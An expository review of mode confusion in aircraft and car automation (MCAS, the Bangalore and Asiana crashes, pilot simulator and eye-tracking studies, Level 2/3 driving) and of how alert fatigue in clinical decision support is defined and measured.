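A hidden mode is an extreme case of missing feedback, because it changes how the system responds without any indication to the operator. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) treats hidden modes as a separate category because they occur so often in incidents. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX fits the paper's description. Barshi and colleagues explain that it was designed to make the aircraft pitch, and its control column feel, as they did in the previous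 model, the 737NG. If it worked as intended, pilots would notice no difference.

Limits on operator authority stop a person from doing something dangerous, but they become dangerous themselves if the system classifies the situation incorrectly. For example, the A320's software prevents pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. When an A320 landed at Warsaw, hydroplaning and other factors made the software treat the aircraft as still airborne, according to a presentation by AVIATE (2024), an aviation project at the University of Illinois. The pilots could not activate the thrust reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

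A milder, related problem arises when the system ignores a command because it has no meaning in the current mode. Joshi and colleagues point out that an operator who gets no sign of the rejection may assume the command worked. Rushby's last repair is an example, since it disables the capture button during ALT CAP.

An unintended side effect is an additional result that the operator did not anticipate, such as the loss of the level-off when the MD-88 captain adjusted his rate of climb. Even a single switch can have complicated side effects. Joshi and colleagues examined a model of a flight guidance system in which one switch turns the flight director, a set of steering cues, on and off, and also affects the display of the current modes. Pressing the switch turns the mode display on if it is off, but turns it off only if the pilot's own flight director was on, the copilot's is off, the autopilot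 is disengaged and the aircraft is not flying too fast. The engineers who wrote the specification had trouble predicting such effects without a formal analysis. The pilot also has to look across at the copilot's display to know what the switch will do, which makes this a minor hidden mode as well.

Some side effects come from features designers added to help. On Airbus aircraft, pilots can dial in a vertical speed and activate it later. Airbus increased the time the value stays in memory from 10 seconds to 45 on the A320 family and several later types, so that crews could prepare earlier for the final descent. The drawback, covered in Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion*, is that the autopilot may change mode by itself and end up with an unsuitable target.

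### Indirect mode changes and the Bangalore crash

An indirect mode change happens without an explicit command from the operator. Designers cannot eliminate these changes entirely, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, because they are part of delegating a task. The MD-88, for example, would be a worse aircraft if its pilots had to start every level-off by hand.

OPEN DESCENT, a mode of the A320, shows that pilots can enter a single mode in several ways. In this mode the aircraft descends with its engines at idle, controls its speed by raising or lowering the nose, and ignores altitude constraints along the route. FlyByWire's *Selected Modes*, the documentation for a simulated A320, lists two ways to activate it. The pilot can pull the altitude knob, or select a speed by hand while the aircraft is in another mode called EXPEDITE. In some circumstances, setting a target altitude below the aircraft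 also activates it. Pulling the knob is a request to descend, but in the other two cases the pilot enters a number and the autopilot changes mode as a result.

The third route played a part in the crash of Indian Airlines flight 605 at Bangalore on 14 February 1990. FAA's *Airbus A320-231* describes an uneventful flight from Bombay with 139 passengers and good visibility on arrival. The pilot in the left seat was flying the first of ten route checks he needed to qualify as a captain, with a check pilot beside him. Bangalore had no instrument landing system, so the crew flew a less precise approach, descending in steps, and reported seeing the runway from seven miles away.

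During the approach, someone made a selection that would have put the aircraft into a climb. According to an FAA briefing (2022), the check pilot evidently spotted the error quickly and then selected an altitude below that of the airport. This put the aircraft into OPEN DESCENT with its engines at idle. The crew soon identified the mode but did not change it, although the rules prohibited its use below 1,000 feet above the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation (1994) reported that the aircraft sank below the normal approach path and touched down on a golf course about 2,300 feet short of the runway.

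Commenting on the inquiry's findings, the Indian government noted that the aircraft could not have entered OPEN DESCENT if the pilot had set 6,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing, because the mode cannot take an aircraft down towards a target above it (FAA, 2022). The inquiry thought it likely that one of the pilots tried to switch off the second flight director late in the approach, and that it stayed on, which confused one of the captains (FAA, 2022).

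The official probable cause, which the FAA (2022) reproduces, is that the pilots failed to grasp the gravity of the situation and move the throttles at once, even after automatic call-outs at 400, 300 and 200 feet, and even though they knew the aircraft was in idle/open descent mode.

Even if the pilots knew which mode was active, they may not have realised that the engines would stay at idle as the aircraft sank, which would be confusion about what the mode does. They may also have understood the mode but reacted too slowly, which would not be mode confusion. It is hard to tell which from their actions alone. The design explains how a small adjustment put the aircraft into an unsuitable mode, but not fully why the two pilots left it there.

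In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson is more critical of designers. She argues that most incidents blamed on human error in highly automated aircraft are better understood as problems in the combined design of the aircraft, its electronics, its displays and the demands on its pilots. The two views are compatible at Bangalore, where moving the throttles in time might have saved the aircraft, and so might software that blocked a prohibited mode that close to the ground.

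The case also shows that the six features overlap. Butler and colleagues provisionally define an indirect mode change as one that happens without any input from the crew. Bangalore does not fit that definition, because the check pilot had just selected an altitude. It does fit the definition used by Joshi and colleagues, which covers mode changes made without an explicit instruction, and it could equally be classed as an unintended side effect. The overlap matters little when engineers use the list as prompts for reviewing a design, but anyone who counts accidents by feature will get different totals depending on the definitions.

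### What a formal check can show

Engineers can automate part of the search for these features. Butler and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to try to prove that their flight guidance model never changed mode without input from the crew. They knew this was false, and the cases where the proof failed gave them a list of indirect mode changes. In one of them, flying too fast switched on the flight director and activated two modes.

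Joshi and colleagues used the same method to find every way into a default mode called ROLL, which becomes active when another mode disengages. They started with 19 known ways, and formal analysis revealed two more. None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification had not managed to list them all without help.

The main advantage of these tools is coverage. Palmer's 22 crews could try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of button presses and altitudes, whereas Murφ tried every combination in its model. Rushby argues, from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, that completely searching a simplified model generally finds more faults than partially testing the real system. He still wanted experiments with pilots, and saw the method as an inexpensive way to catch some problems earlier.

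His simplifications mostly err on the safe side. The model has no altitudes or speeds, so it allows physically impossible sequences, such as the aircraft "arriving" at its target before coming near it. These extra sequences can produce false alarms, but they can't hide a conflict between the modes and the pilot's beliefs that realistic sequences would reveal. However, Rushby said he had no idea whether his rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot. The evidence that the surprise can happen to a pilot comes from Palmer's simulator, and Rushby used the model to explain how it happens.

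The larger weakness of this analysis is that Rushby chose a pilots' mental model that he found plausible rather than measuring one. Rushby and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that one pilot's actual beliefs would reveal only how the design might confuse that pilot, whereas a generic model, taken from training manuals or from a simple expectation such as "this button should behave like a toggle", can show whether the design is prone to confuse people. That defense is fair when the aim is to find faults, because a mismatch with a belief that many pilots could easily hold deserves attention even if nobody has counted how many do.

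It is much weaker support for declaring a design safe, because the result, like the one for the wheelchair, holds only for the mental model that was checked. Javaux and Polson had proposed that people unconsciously simplify what they learn by dropping the parts they rarely use. To get closer to the mental models of real pilots, Rushby suggested simplifying the training manual's model in the same way and checking the result against the machine. The MD-88's exception, which matters only if a pilot makes an adjustment in the last seconds of a climb, is the sort of detail that people would drop.

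Even with an accurate mental model, Rushby's method does not cover pilots who have too much to attend to, or who know the right model but fail to recall it in time. It also cannot estimate how often a surprise will occur or how much harm it will do. Butler and colleagues caution that, with any proof, nobody can guarantee that the engineers have thought of every property that matters and stated each one correctly.

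### Hazard analysis

Leveson's more recent work uses a broader method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and draw the system as a set of controllers, human and automated, that give commands and receive feedback. They ask when each command would be dangerous and what could lead a controller to give it anyway. Each controller has a "process model" of what it controls, which for a human is a mental model. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to mode confusion, using the Boeing 777 autopilot as an example.

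On the MD-88, the dangerous command would be a change of vertical speed during ALT CAP. A captain might give it because he believes that the capture still limits the climb, and the only sign that it doesn't is that one word has disappeared from a small window. An analyst could write a requirement to prevent this, for example that the autopilot must keep the altitude limit until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot deliberately removes it. Leveson and Palmer's fix is much the same.

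STPA can cover causes that a state machine leaves out. Bishop and colleagues include organizations and safety culture among the components it can examine, so an analysis of Bangalore could cover the prohibition on OPEN DESCENT near the ground and the training that went with it, as well as the software. But STPA doesn't search exhaustively. Unless the analysts also build a formal model, they have to think of each dangerous sequence themselves. The two methods work well together because the hazard analysis can identify which confusions would be dangerous, and the model checker can then look for every sequence that leads to them.

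*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), from the MIT group that works on STPA, accepts that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argues that thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident. It recommends removing hazards where possible, for instance by cutting unnecessary complexity. For the MD-88, that would favour keeping the altitude limit in force when the pilot turns the wheel, rather than giving a more noticeable warning that the limit no longer applies.

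## How often pilots and drivers lose track of the mode

Formal analysis can show that a design allows mode confusion, but not how often it happens. The most useful figure would be a rate per flight or per hour of driving, but this is hard to obtain because most confusion does no harm and nobody records it. Researchers have instead put pilots in simulators and drivers in test cars, set up situations likely to confuse them, and counted how many had trouble.

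### Twenty pilots in a 737 simulator

After their survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots, Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on the same aircraft. Fourteen already flew it for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator that did not move. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind and noted what the pilot did.

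The researchers planned the flight around problems they had found in the survey and in training sessions. Some tests were events, such as an equipment failure. Others were questions about what the automation would do, which the researchers asked when the pilot was not busy.

Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The unusual situations were much harder.

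Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle moves the throttle levers automatically. During takeoff it pushes them forward to takeoff power, and below 64 knots it pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots it enters a mode called throttle hold, in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. A pilot who stops at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle, or the engines may return to takeoff power while the aircraft is braking.

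Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised what they had missed. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, "just in case". Sarter and Woods judged that 13 of the 20 pilots (65%), including these two, did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. The figure may be slightly too low, because one of the four pilots who answered correctly thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

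The three who corrected themselves knew how the autothrottle worked but did not apply this knowledge until someone mentioned it. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. A reminder was enough for them but did not help the 13, who needed to learn something new.

Another question concerned the approach mode, in which the autopilot follows two radio beams down to the runway, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for angle of descent. The researchers asked how the pilots would leave this mode if a controller suddenly told them to turn and change altitude because of other traffic. Three methods work on the 737-300. Three pilots knew all of them, three knew two, seven knew none, and the remaining seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that does not. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button a second time would switch the mode off, and with another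 aircraft approaching they would have had no time to discover the mistake.

The researchers also made the glideslope signal fail at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indication and the steering bars vanished from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The only warning was a flag on a backup instrument, the standby attitude indicator. Some pilots took several minutes to notice the failure, although they were looking at the main display, because nothing new appeared there. Like the MD-88 captain, they had to notice that something was missing. Once they knew of the failure, 54% could say what it meant, but only 15% knew how a failure below 1,500 feet would differ, and 23% could answer neither question. These percentages cannot all come from a group of 20, so some pilots' answers are probably missing.

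The pilots also did badly at anticipation, which is part of mode awareness. Only five could predict both of the important messages that the mode display shows during the takeoff run, and three could predict neither. Only five knew the height at which the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available.

In other cases the researchers observed the confusion directly. Eight pilots, five of them experienced on the aircraft type, switched on the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Seven pilots entered a new target at least once and then forgot to activate the mode that would use it. Five of these seven were among the six trainees, so experience evidently protects against this slip, but it made a major difference to only three of the other tasks.

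This is good evidence about what the pilots knew, but it does not mean that 65% of pilots would mishandle a real aborted takeoff, partly because they were describing the procedure and not carrying it out. A pilot who felt the levers creep forward might react at once. On the other hand, the pilots had time to think, and a real emergency would allow them very little. Sarter and Woods also chose situations they expected to cause trouble, most of which are rare in ordinary flying. Pilots in a simulator expect trouble too, which probably makes them more watchful than they would be on a routine flight.

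A later and larger survey suggests that the gaps in knowledge have persisted. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which automation that was working properly did something unexpected, and analysed 178 of the questionnaires. Of the pilots asked why the autopilot had flown through the localizer beam after a sharp turn towards it, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. The cause is fairly easy to see, because a pilot flying by hand can make the same overshoot.

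In another event, which resembled the MD-88 case, the pilot set a new altitude below the aircraft as it began to level off, and the aircraft kept climbing. For this event, 49% of pilots answered correctly. Pilots cannot see the relevant calculations when the flight computer misses the altitude limits along a descent route, and only 21% answered correctly about that event as a result. Flight experience did not predict which pilots would do well. Pilots also judged their own knowledge poorly, as fewer than 5% said they knew only a small amount about automation. These results may understate what pilots know about their own aircraft, because some of the events might not have applied to the aircraft they flew, and the researchers counted blank answers as wrong.

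### What pilots look at

A pilot may understand every mode and still not notice which one is active. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens investigated this in a 2007 study that recorded where pilots looked. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers included several awkward events in the flight and tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation afterwards.

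*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reports where pilots looked during an approach on autopilot. They spent 14% of their time looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banked or pitched, 9% looking at the airspeed, and 2% looking at the mode display. That 2% may be enough, since the display holds only a few words and often stays the same for minutes. It matters more whether pilots look when it changes.

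On the 747-400, a green box surrounds a new mode for the first ten seconds. The researchers counted how often pilots had still not looked at it after 20 seconds:

| Kind of mode change | Share not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the new mode | 34% |
| The automation changed mode, as a pilot would expect | 31% |
| The automation changed mode less predictably | 40% |

Pilots most often missed the mode changes that were hardest to predict. The difference is modest, but it fits Mumaw's view that monitoring depends on knowledge. On this view, pilots look at the mode display when they think it is about to change, so they are more likely to miss changes they don't foresee.

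A smaller experiment by Björklund and colleagues in 2006, which Mumaw and colleagues also describe, found something similar. Six crews each flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London twice. Their procedures required them to look at each mode change, verify it and call it out. The pilots called out 146 of the 521 mode changes on the 12 flights. In 114 of those callouts, the pilot had not looked at the mode display first and was apparently announcing what it should show.

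The eye-tracker recorded usable data for 418 of the changes, and the crews failed to look at 40% of them within 20 seconds, or about 14 on each short flight. Hardly any real flights between Amsterdam and London get into difficulty, so an unseen mode change must usually be harmless, either because the pilots correctly assume what the new mode is or because it makes no difference at the time.

*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes Boeing researchers as saying that 30–40% of the changes marked by the green box "go undetected". This figure matches the eye-tracking results, but failing to detect a change is not quite the same as failing to look at the display. Some pilots may have learned of a change from the aircraft's movement, while others looked at the display but missed what it meant.

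The 747 study shows how often pilots can look at a mode display without noticing that it is wrong. Three times during each flight, the researchers made the display show the wrong mode for that part of the flight and left it there for several minutes. The pilots looked at these false displays on 31 occasions and called out an error once. Some may have noticed and said nothing, particularly if the aircraft seemed to be flying normally, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did.

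In another test, the 747 cruised in a mode called VNAV ALT, in which it holds its altitude and will not start down at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots changed to the correct mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the words "VNAV ALT" and done nothing. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why. An eye-tracker cannot show whether the nine failed to take in the words or read them correctly without knowing what the mode does.

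### Measuring mode awareness

Mode awareness is a state of mind, so researchers have to infer it from what people look at, do or say, and each of these can be misleading.

Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why looking at a display does not prove that a pilot has noticed what it shows. The pilot's mind may wander, or the pilot may be listening to a complicated radio instruction while looking at the display. Strong expectations can also stop people from seeing what is in front of them. Before the crash of Spanair flight 5022, for example, a visual check of the wing flaps failed to reveal that they were in the wrong position for takeoff. Pilots also pick up some changes from the corner of the eye, so they may be aware of a change they never looked at directly.

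Mumaw and Billman consider the right control action at the right moment perhaps the best evidence of mode awareness, since a pilot who corrects the mode has usually seen it, understood it and worked out what will follow. But people can also do the right thing without understanding it, like the pilot who would have disconnected the autothrottle out of habit. Inaction is also ambiguous, as the nine pilots in VNAV ALT show.

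One way to test whether a pilot knows the mode is to hide the display for a moment and ask what it showed. This interrupts the work and may teach pilots to memorise the display in case they are asked again. Asking after the flight avoids both problems, but by then the pilot may have forgotten something they were aware of at the time.

A question can also create the awareness it is supposed to measure. Three pilots remembered the autothrottle only when Sarter and Woods asked specifically about it. If the researchers had asked that question first, they would have counted 13 pilots with a problem instead of 16 and learned nothing about inert knowledge.

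For this reason Mumaw and Billman recommend combining measures to find where the process broke down. Suppose a pilot fails to correct a wrong mode. If eye-tracking shows that she never looked at the mode display, the problem is probably attention. If she looked but cannot say which mode was active, she did not take it in. If she can name the mode but is wrong about what it does, she lacks knowledge. The 747 study came close to this by combining eye-tracking with the pilots' actions and a test of their knowledge.

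### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The crew were too high on a visual approach. The pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster, but the altitude set on the control panel was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. As in throttle hold on the 737, the levers stay where the pilot leaves them, which in this case was at idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change.

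The aircraft was now descending steeply and slowing. At 500 feet its speed was 137 knots, correct for landing, but the speed kept falling. At about 200 feet the crew realized they were too low and too slow. They did not try to abandon the landing until below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

According to the NTSB, the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" was part of the probable cause. Since he had not meant to switch it off, he was presumably still relying on the autothrottle to move the levers and keep the aircraft at its approach speed. Most of the 737 pilots had made the opposite mistake about the aborted takeoff, because they did not allow for the possibility that the autothrottle would move the levers against their wishes.

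Besides confusion about the mode, the NTSB blamed the crew's poor management of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. A pilot who had watched the airspeed would have discovered the problem without knowing anything about HOLD. Contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reported.

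An investigation like this can explain one case of confusion in far more detail than an experiment can. But investigators study flights that ended badly, so they learn little about how many other crews entered HOLD by accident and noticed in time. Comparing accidents with one another has the same limitation. An industry safety team examined 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost awareness of what the aircraft was doing. Mumaw and Billman write that in all 18, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand. Attention also moves away on thousands of uneventful flights, so these cases cannot show how dangerous that is.

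Pilots' own reports of minor incidents are more numerous, and Rosenkrans gives some examples from a NASA collection. A DC-9 captain reported that his first officer, while cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe, had knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. The crew noticed when an alert sounded. In a Boeing 737, turbulence from another aircraft changed the autopilot's mode during a turn, and the crew strayed about 70 degrees from their assigned heading before a controller corrected them. These reports come only from crews who discovered their error and chose to report it, so they cannot give a rate either.

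How often mode confusion leads to danger depends on how often the wrong mode becomes active and how often the crew fail to notice in time. Experiments can estimate only the second. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett studied an error like the one behind the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 in France, when the crew were mistaken about which vertical mode they had selected. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode, which made the aircraft descend much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this until they were well off the correct path. This high failure rate applies only once the wrong mode is active, which may be very rare.

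### Drivers with two levels of automation

Drivers have far less training than these pilots. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 people driving a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 automation on a public highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. All of them commuted by car and regularly used adaptive cruise control. The test car, a modified Volvo, had a Level 2 system that steered and kept its distance from the car ahead. For Level 3, a researcher hidden in the back seat drove while the participant believed the car was driving itself.

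The researchers explained both systems beforehand, much as a car dealer might. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel at Level 2 but could let go at Level 3. They drove for about 45 minutes, with one dashboard design on the way out and another on the way back. Each leg included about eight minutes of Level 3. The drivers thought aloud while cameras recorded them, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

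| What drivers did | Times observed | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

Kim and colleagues give two figures for the second row, four drivers in the text and 15 in the results table, so only the count of 19 attempts is usable.

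They count all of these as mode confusion, broadly defined, but some of the behaviour has other explanations. A driver who keeps hold of the wheel at Level 3 may know which mode is on but not trust it. One who tries to start Level 3 in the wrong place may be learning by trial and error how the car works. Taking one's hands off the wheel at Level 2 is more worrying, and in nine of the 11 cases the drivers let go completely. They may have thought they were at Level 3, misunderstood what Level 2 required, or been testing the car. The drivers in the other two cases, whose hands hovered beside the wheel, were probably testing it. Plum and Shi's warning against measuring mode confusion by counting inappropriate actions clearly applies here.

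The clearest cases are three drivers who did not know which mode they were in after taking over from Level 3. One said, "I was not exactly clear on what kind of mode I was in." Two had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to Level 2, but it switched to fully manual driving. A driver who expects Level 2 may wait for the car to brake when the driver has to do it. All three were confused only the first time it happened, which suggests that people learn this rule quickly.

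It is less certain whether they learn the others. The drivers who kept switching off Level 2 by touching a pedal did so because they did not understand why it was switching off. The sessions were short and there were researchers in the car, so the results describe people's first hour with such a system better than their first year. Drivers are also likely to switch off Level 3 by accidentally touching the brake or steering wheel, but the study could not reveal this error because the researchers had told them, for safety, not to touch either during Level 3.

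Every driver in the Gothenburg study had both levels, so the study cannot show whether having two is worse than having one. An earlier experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues made that comparison and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that drivers who alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 made more mode errors than they did with Level 2 alone. One possible reason is that a driver who has just spent several minutes at Level 3 with nothing to do continues, out of habit, to do nothing when the car returns to Level 2.

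In an on-road study of Level 2 automation by Wilson and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues also describe, drivers did not notice that they had accidentally switched the system off, even though the car gave sound and visual signals. Often they realised only when the car did not slow down as they expected.

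## What alert fatigue is and how it is measured

Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by exposure to many alerts of little use. The drivers who missed the signals that Level 2 had switched off did not necessarily have it, as they may just have been busy with the traffic. To blame alert fatigue, we would need to know that they once responded properly to such signals and stopped after too many useless ones.

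Researchers have not settled on a definition of alert fatigue. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quote an older definition, in which a physician becomes less responsive to a particular type of alert after seeing it repeatedly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, describe it more broadly, saying that excessive or irrelevant alerts lead people to engage with alerts too little to give patients appropriate care. This description allows for causes other than repetition, such as the total number of alerts.

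### Four reasons for dismissing an alert

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, a warning appears about a dangerous combination, and she dismisses it. People might call this alert fatigue in any of four situations:

- Overload: she has too many alerts and too much other work to read each one properly.
- Desensitisation: she has seen the same warning so often that it barely registers.
- Distrust: she notices the warning, but earlier ones like it were nearly always false or trivial, so she assumes this one is too.
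- Correct dismissal: she reads the warning, sees that it does not matter for this patient, and carries on.

Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in how well an operator responds to alerts, and it can develop through desensitisation or distrust. An operator who correctly dismisses an alert does not have alert fatigue. Nor does an overloaded operator who responds properly again once the rush is over, though overload can lead to alert fatigue if she gets into the habit of dismissing everything.

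The remedy depends on which of these is happening. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that a hospital could reduce overload by cutting uninformative alerts or simplifying the work, and reduce desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look. A new colour would do little for a doctor who distrusts the alerts, since they would still be unreliable. If she is right to dismiss them, the hospital should change the alerts rather than her behaviour.

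### A clinician who overrides 95% of alerts

If a clinician receives 100 alerts, only five of which call for action, and she acts on those five and overrides the rest, her override rate is 95%. She does not have alert fatigue, because she was right every time, although the unnecessary alerts still wasted her time.

A colleague receives the same 100 alerts and also overrides 95, so his override rate is the same as hers. However, the five he accepts are useless, and he dismisses all five that matter. Even this does not prove alert fatigue, because he may have responded badly since his first day, in which case he probably needs training.

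A clinician's record of correct responses is evidence of attention only if some of the alerts called for action. In a month when none did, a clinician who dismissed every alert unread would have a perfect record.

Clinicians who override alerts at very high rates are sometimes wrong to do so. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals whose staff overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. On the wards, the system produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Staff recorded no reason for 37.7% of overrides. The researchers assessed a sample of 307 alerts and found that staff were most often wrong when they overrode drug allergy alerts.

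*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices in the United States that had screened their drug-interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Many of the other overrides increased patients' risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

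### How often people override alerts

Override rates are the most widely available figures on the scale of alert fatigue. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

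The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. This range probably reflects differences in the alerts and the standards of judgement as well as in behaviour, and it makes any single average nearly meaningless. Only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes, so there is much more evidence about how people respond to alerts than about harm to patients.

Override rates have long been high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found a rate of 92% at one hospital, and lists rates of 58%, 88% and 95% from early studies and between 91% and 96% from recent ones. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) analysed 342,338 opioid allergy warnings at two Boston hospitals from 2004 to 2013 and found that the override rate rose over the decade, to 89.7%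 in the last year.

A rising override rate may reflect inaccurate allergy records rather than growing fatigue. In the Boston records, 38.2% of the listed reactions were not true allergies and included problems such as an upset stomach. If a nurse records a patient's nausea after morphine as an allergy, the computer may warn doctors whenever they prescribe that patient an opioid, and they may be right to ignore the warning. As such entries accumulate, the override rate could rise without anyone becoming less attentive.

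A falling override rate can be just as misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital then removes 50 of those 93. They now override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. The whole drop could therefore have come from removing alerts, even if pharmacists treated the remaining ones as before.

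Researchers studying bedside monitors count alarms more often than overrides. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites work by Burdick and colleagues in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms in clinical settings were invalid. It also cites a review by Cvach that reported up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care, or about one every four minutes. Wearable monitors have similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerting, 30 of which reported negative effects. Some nurses ignored the alarms, and some switched them off.

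Analysts who watch for computer intrusions face the same difficulty. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alahmadi and colleagues, in which analysts learned to ignore whole classes of alert that had harmless local explanations. An organisation's nightly backup, for instance, might look like someone stealing files. An analyst who dismisses that alert every night is right until an intruder does something similar, and then the habit causes the analyst to miss the attack.

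### Measuring the decline

Ray and colleagues investigated how researchers decide whether alert fatigue is present. They examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians, assuming that such reviews would have to state a standard definition. Only one gave a measurable definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Ray and colleagues therefore recorded what the reviews had measured instead.

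| Measure | Reviews reporting it (of 22) | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 12 | How people responded |
| Share of alerts overridden | 10 | Whether overriding was right |
| Share of alerts accepted | 10 | Whether accepting was right |
| Positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are true) | 7 | How people responded |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate or inappropriate | 3 | Whether responses had become worse |

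They propose a measure that requires a change over time. Researchers would first decide, ideally from explicit criteria, which response to each alert was appropriate. They would then establish a baseline and watch for a statistically significant, sustained fall from it, after allowing for other influences such as seasonal workload. If A₀ is the share of appropriate responses in the baseline period and A₁ is the share later on, the extent of the fatigue is

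A₀ − A₁.

If alert fatigue is measured as a decline in the share of appropriate responses, a clinician who correctly overrides 95% of alerts shows no fatigue, because her share stays at 100%.

But the measure could badly understate her fatigue if she did develop it. Suppose she starts dismissing all 100 alerts unread. She is still right about the 95 useless ones, so her share of appropriate responses falls only from 100% to 95%, even though she now misses every alert that matters. A hospital could solve this by calculating the share separately for alerts that call for action, where it would fall from 100% to zero. But such alerts are rare, so it could take a long time to collect enough of them to detect a fall.

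A baseline is also hard to establish. If staff have worked with poor alerts for ten years, their responses may have declined long before anyone starts measuring. New employees or a newly installed system would give a better starting point. Expert judgement is expensive, which may be why few reviews report whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues present their measure as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

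Ray and colleagues also suggest looking for fatigue by comparing types of alert. In one study they cite, drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. They think that fatigue would have produced similar override rates for every type. They suspect that clinicians underestimated the importance of these alerts, perhaps because of poor design. If so, a hospital should make the severity of an interaction clearer, since cutting the number of alerts could remove ones that patients need.

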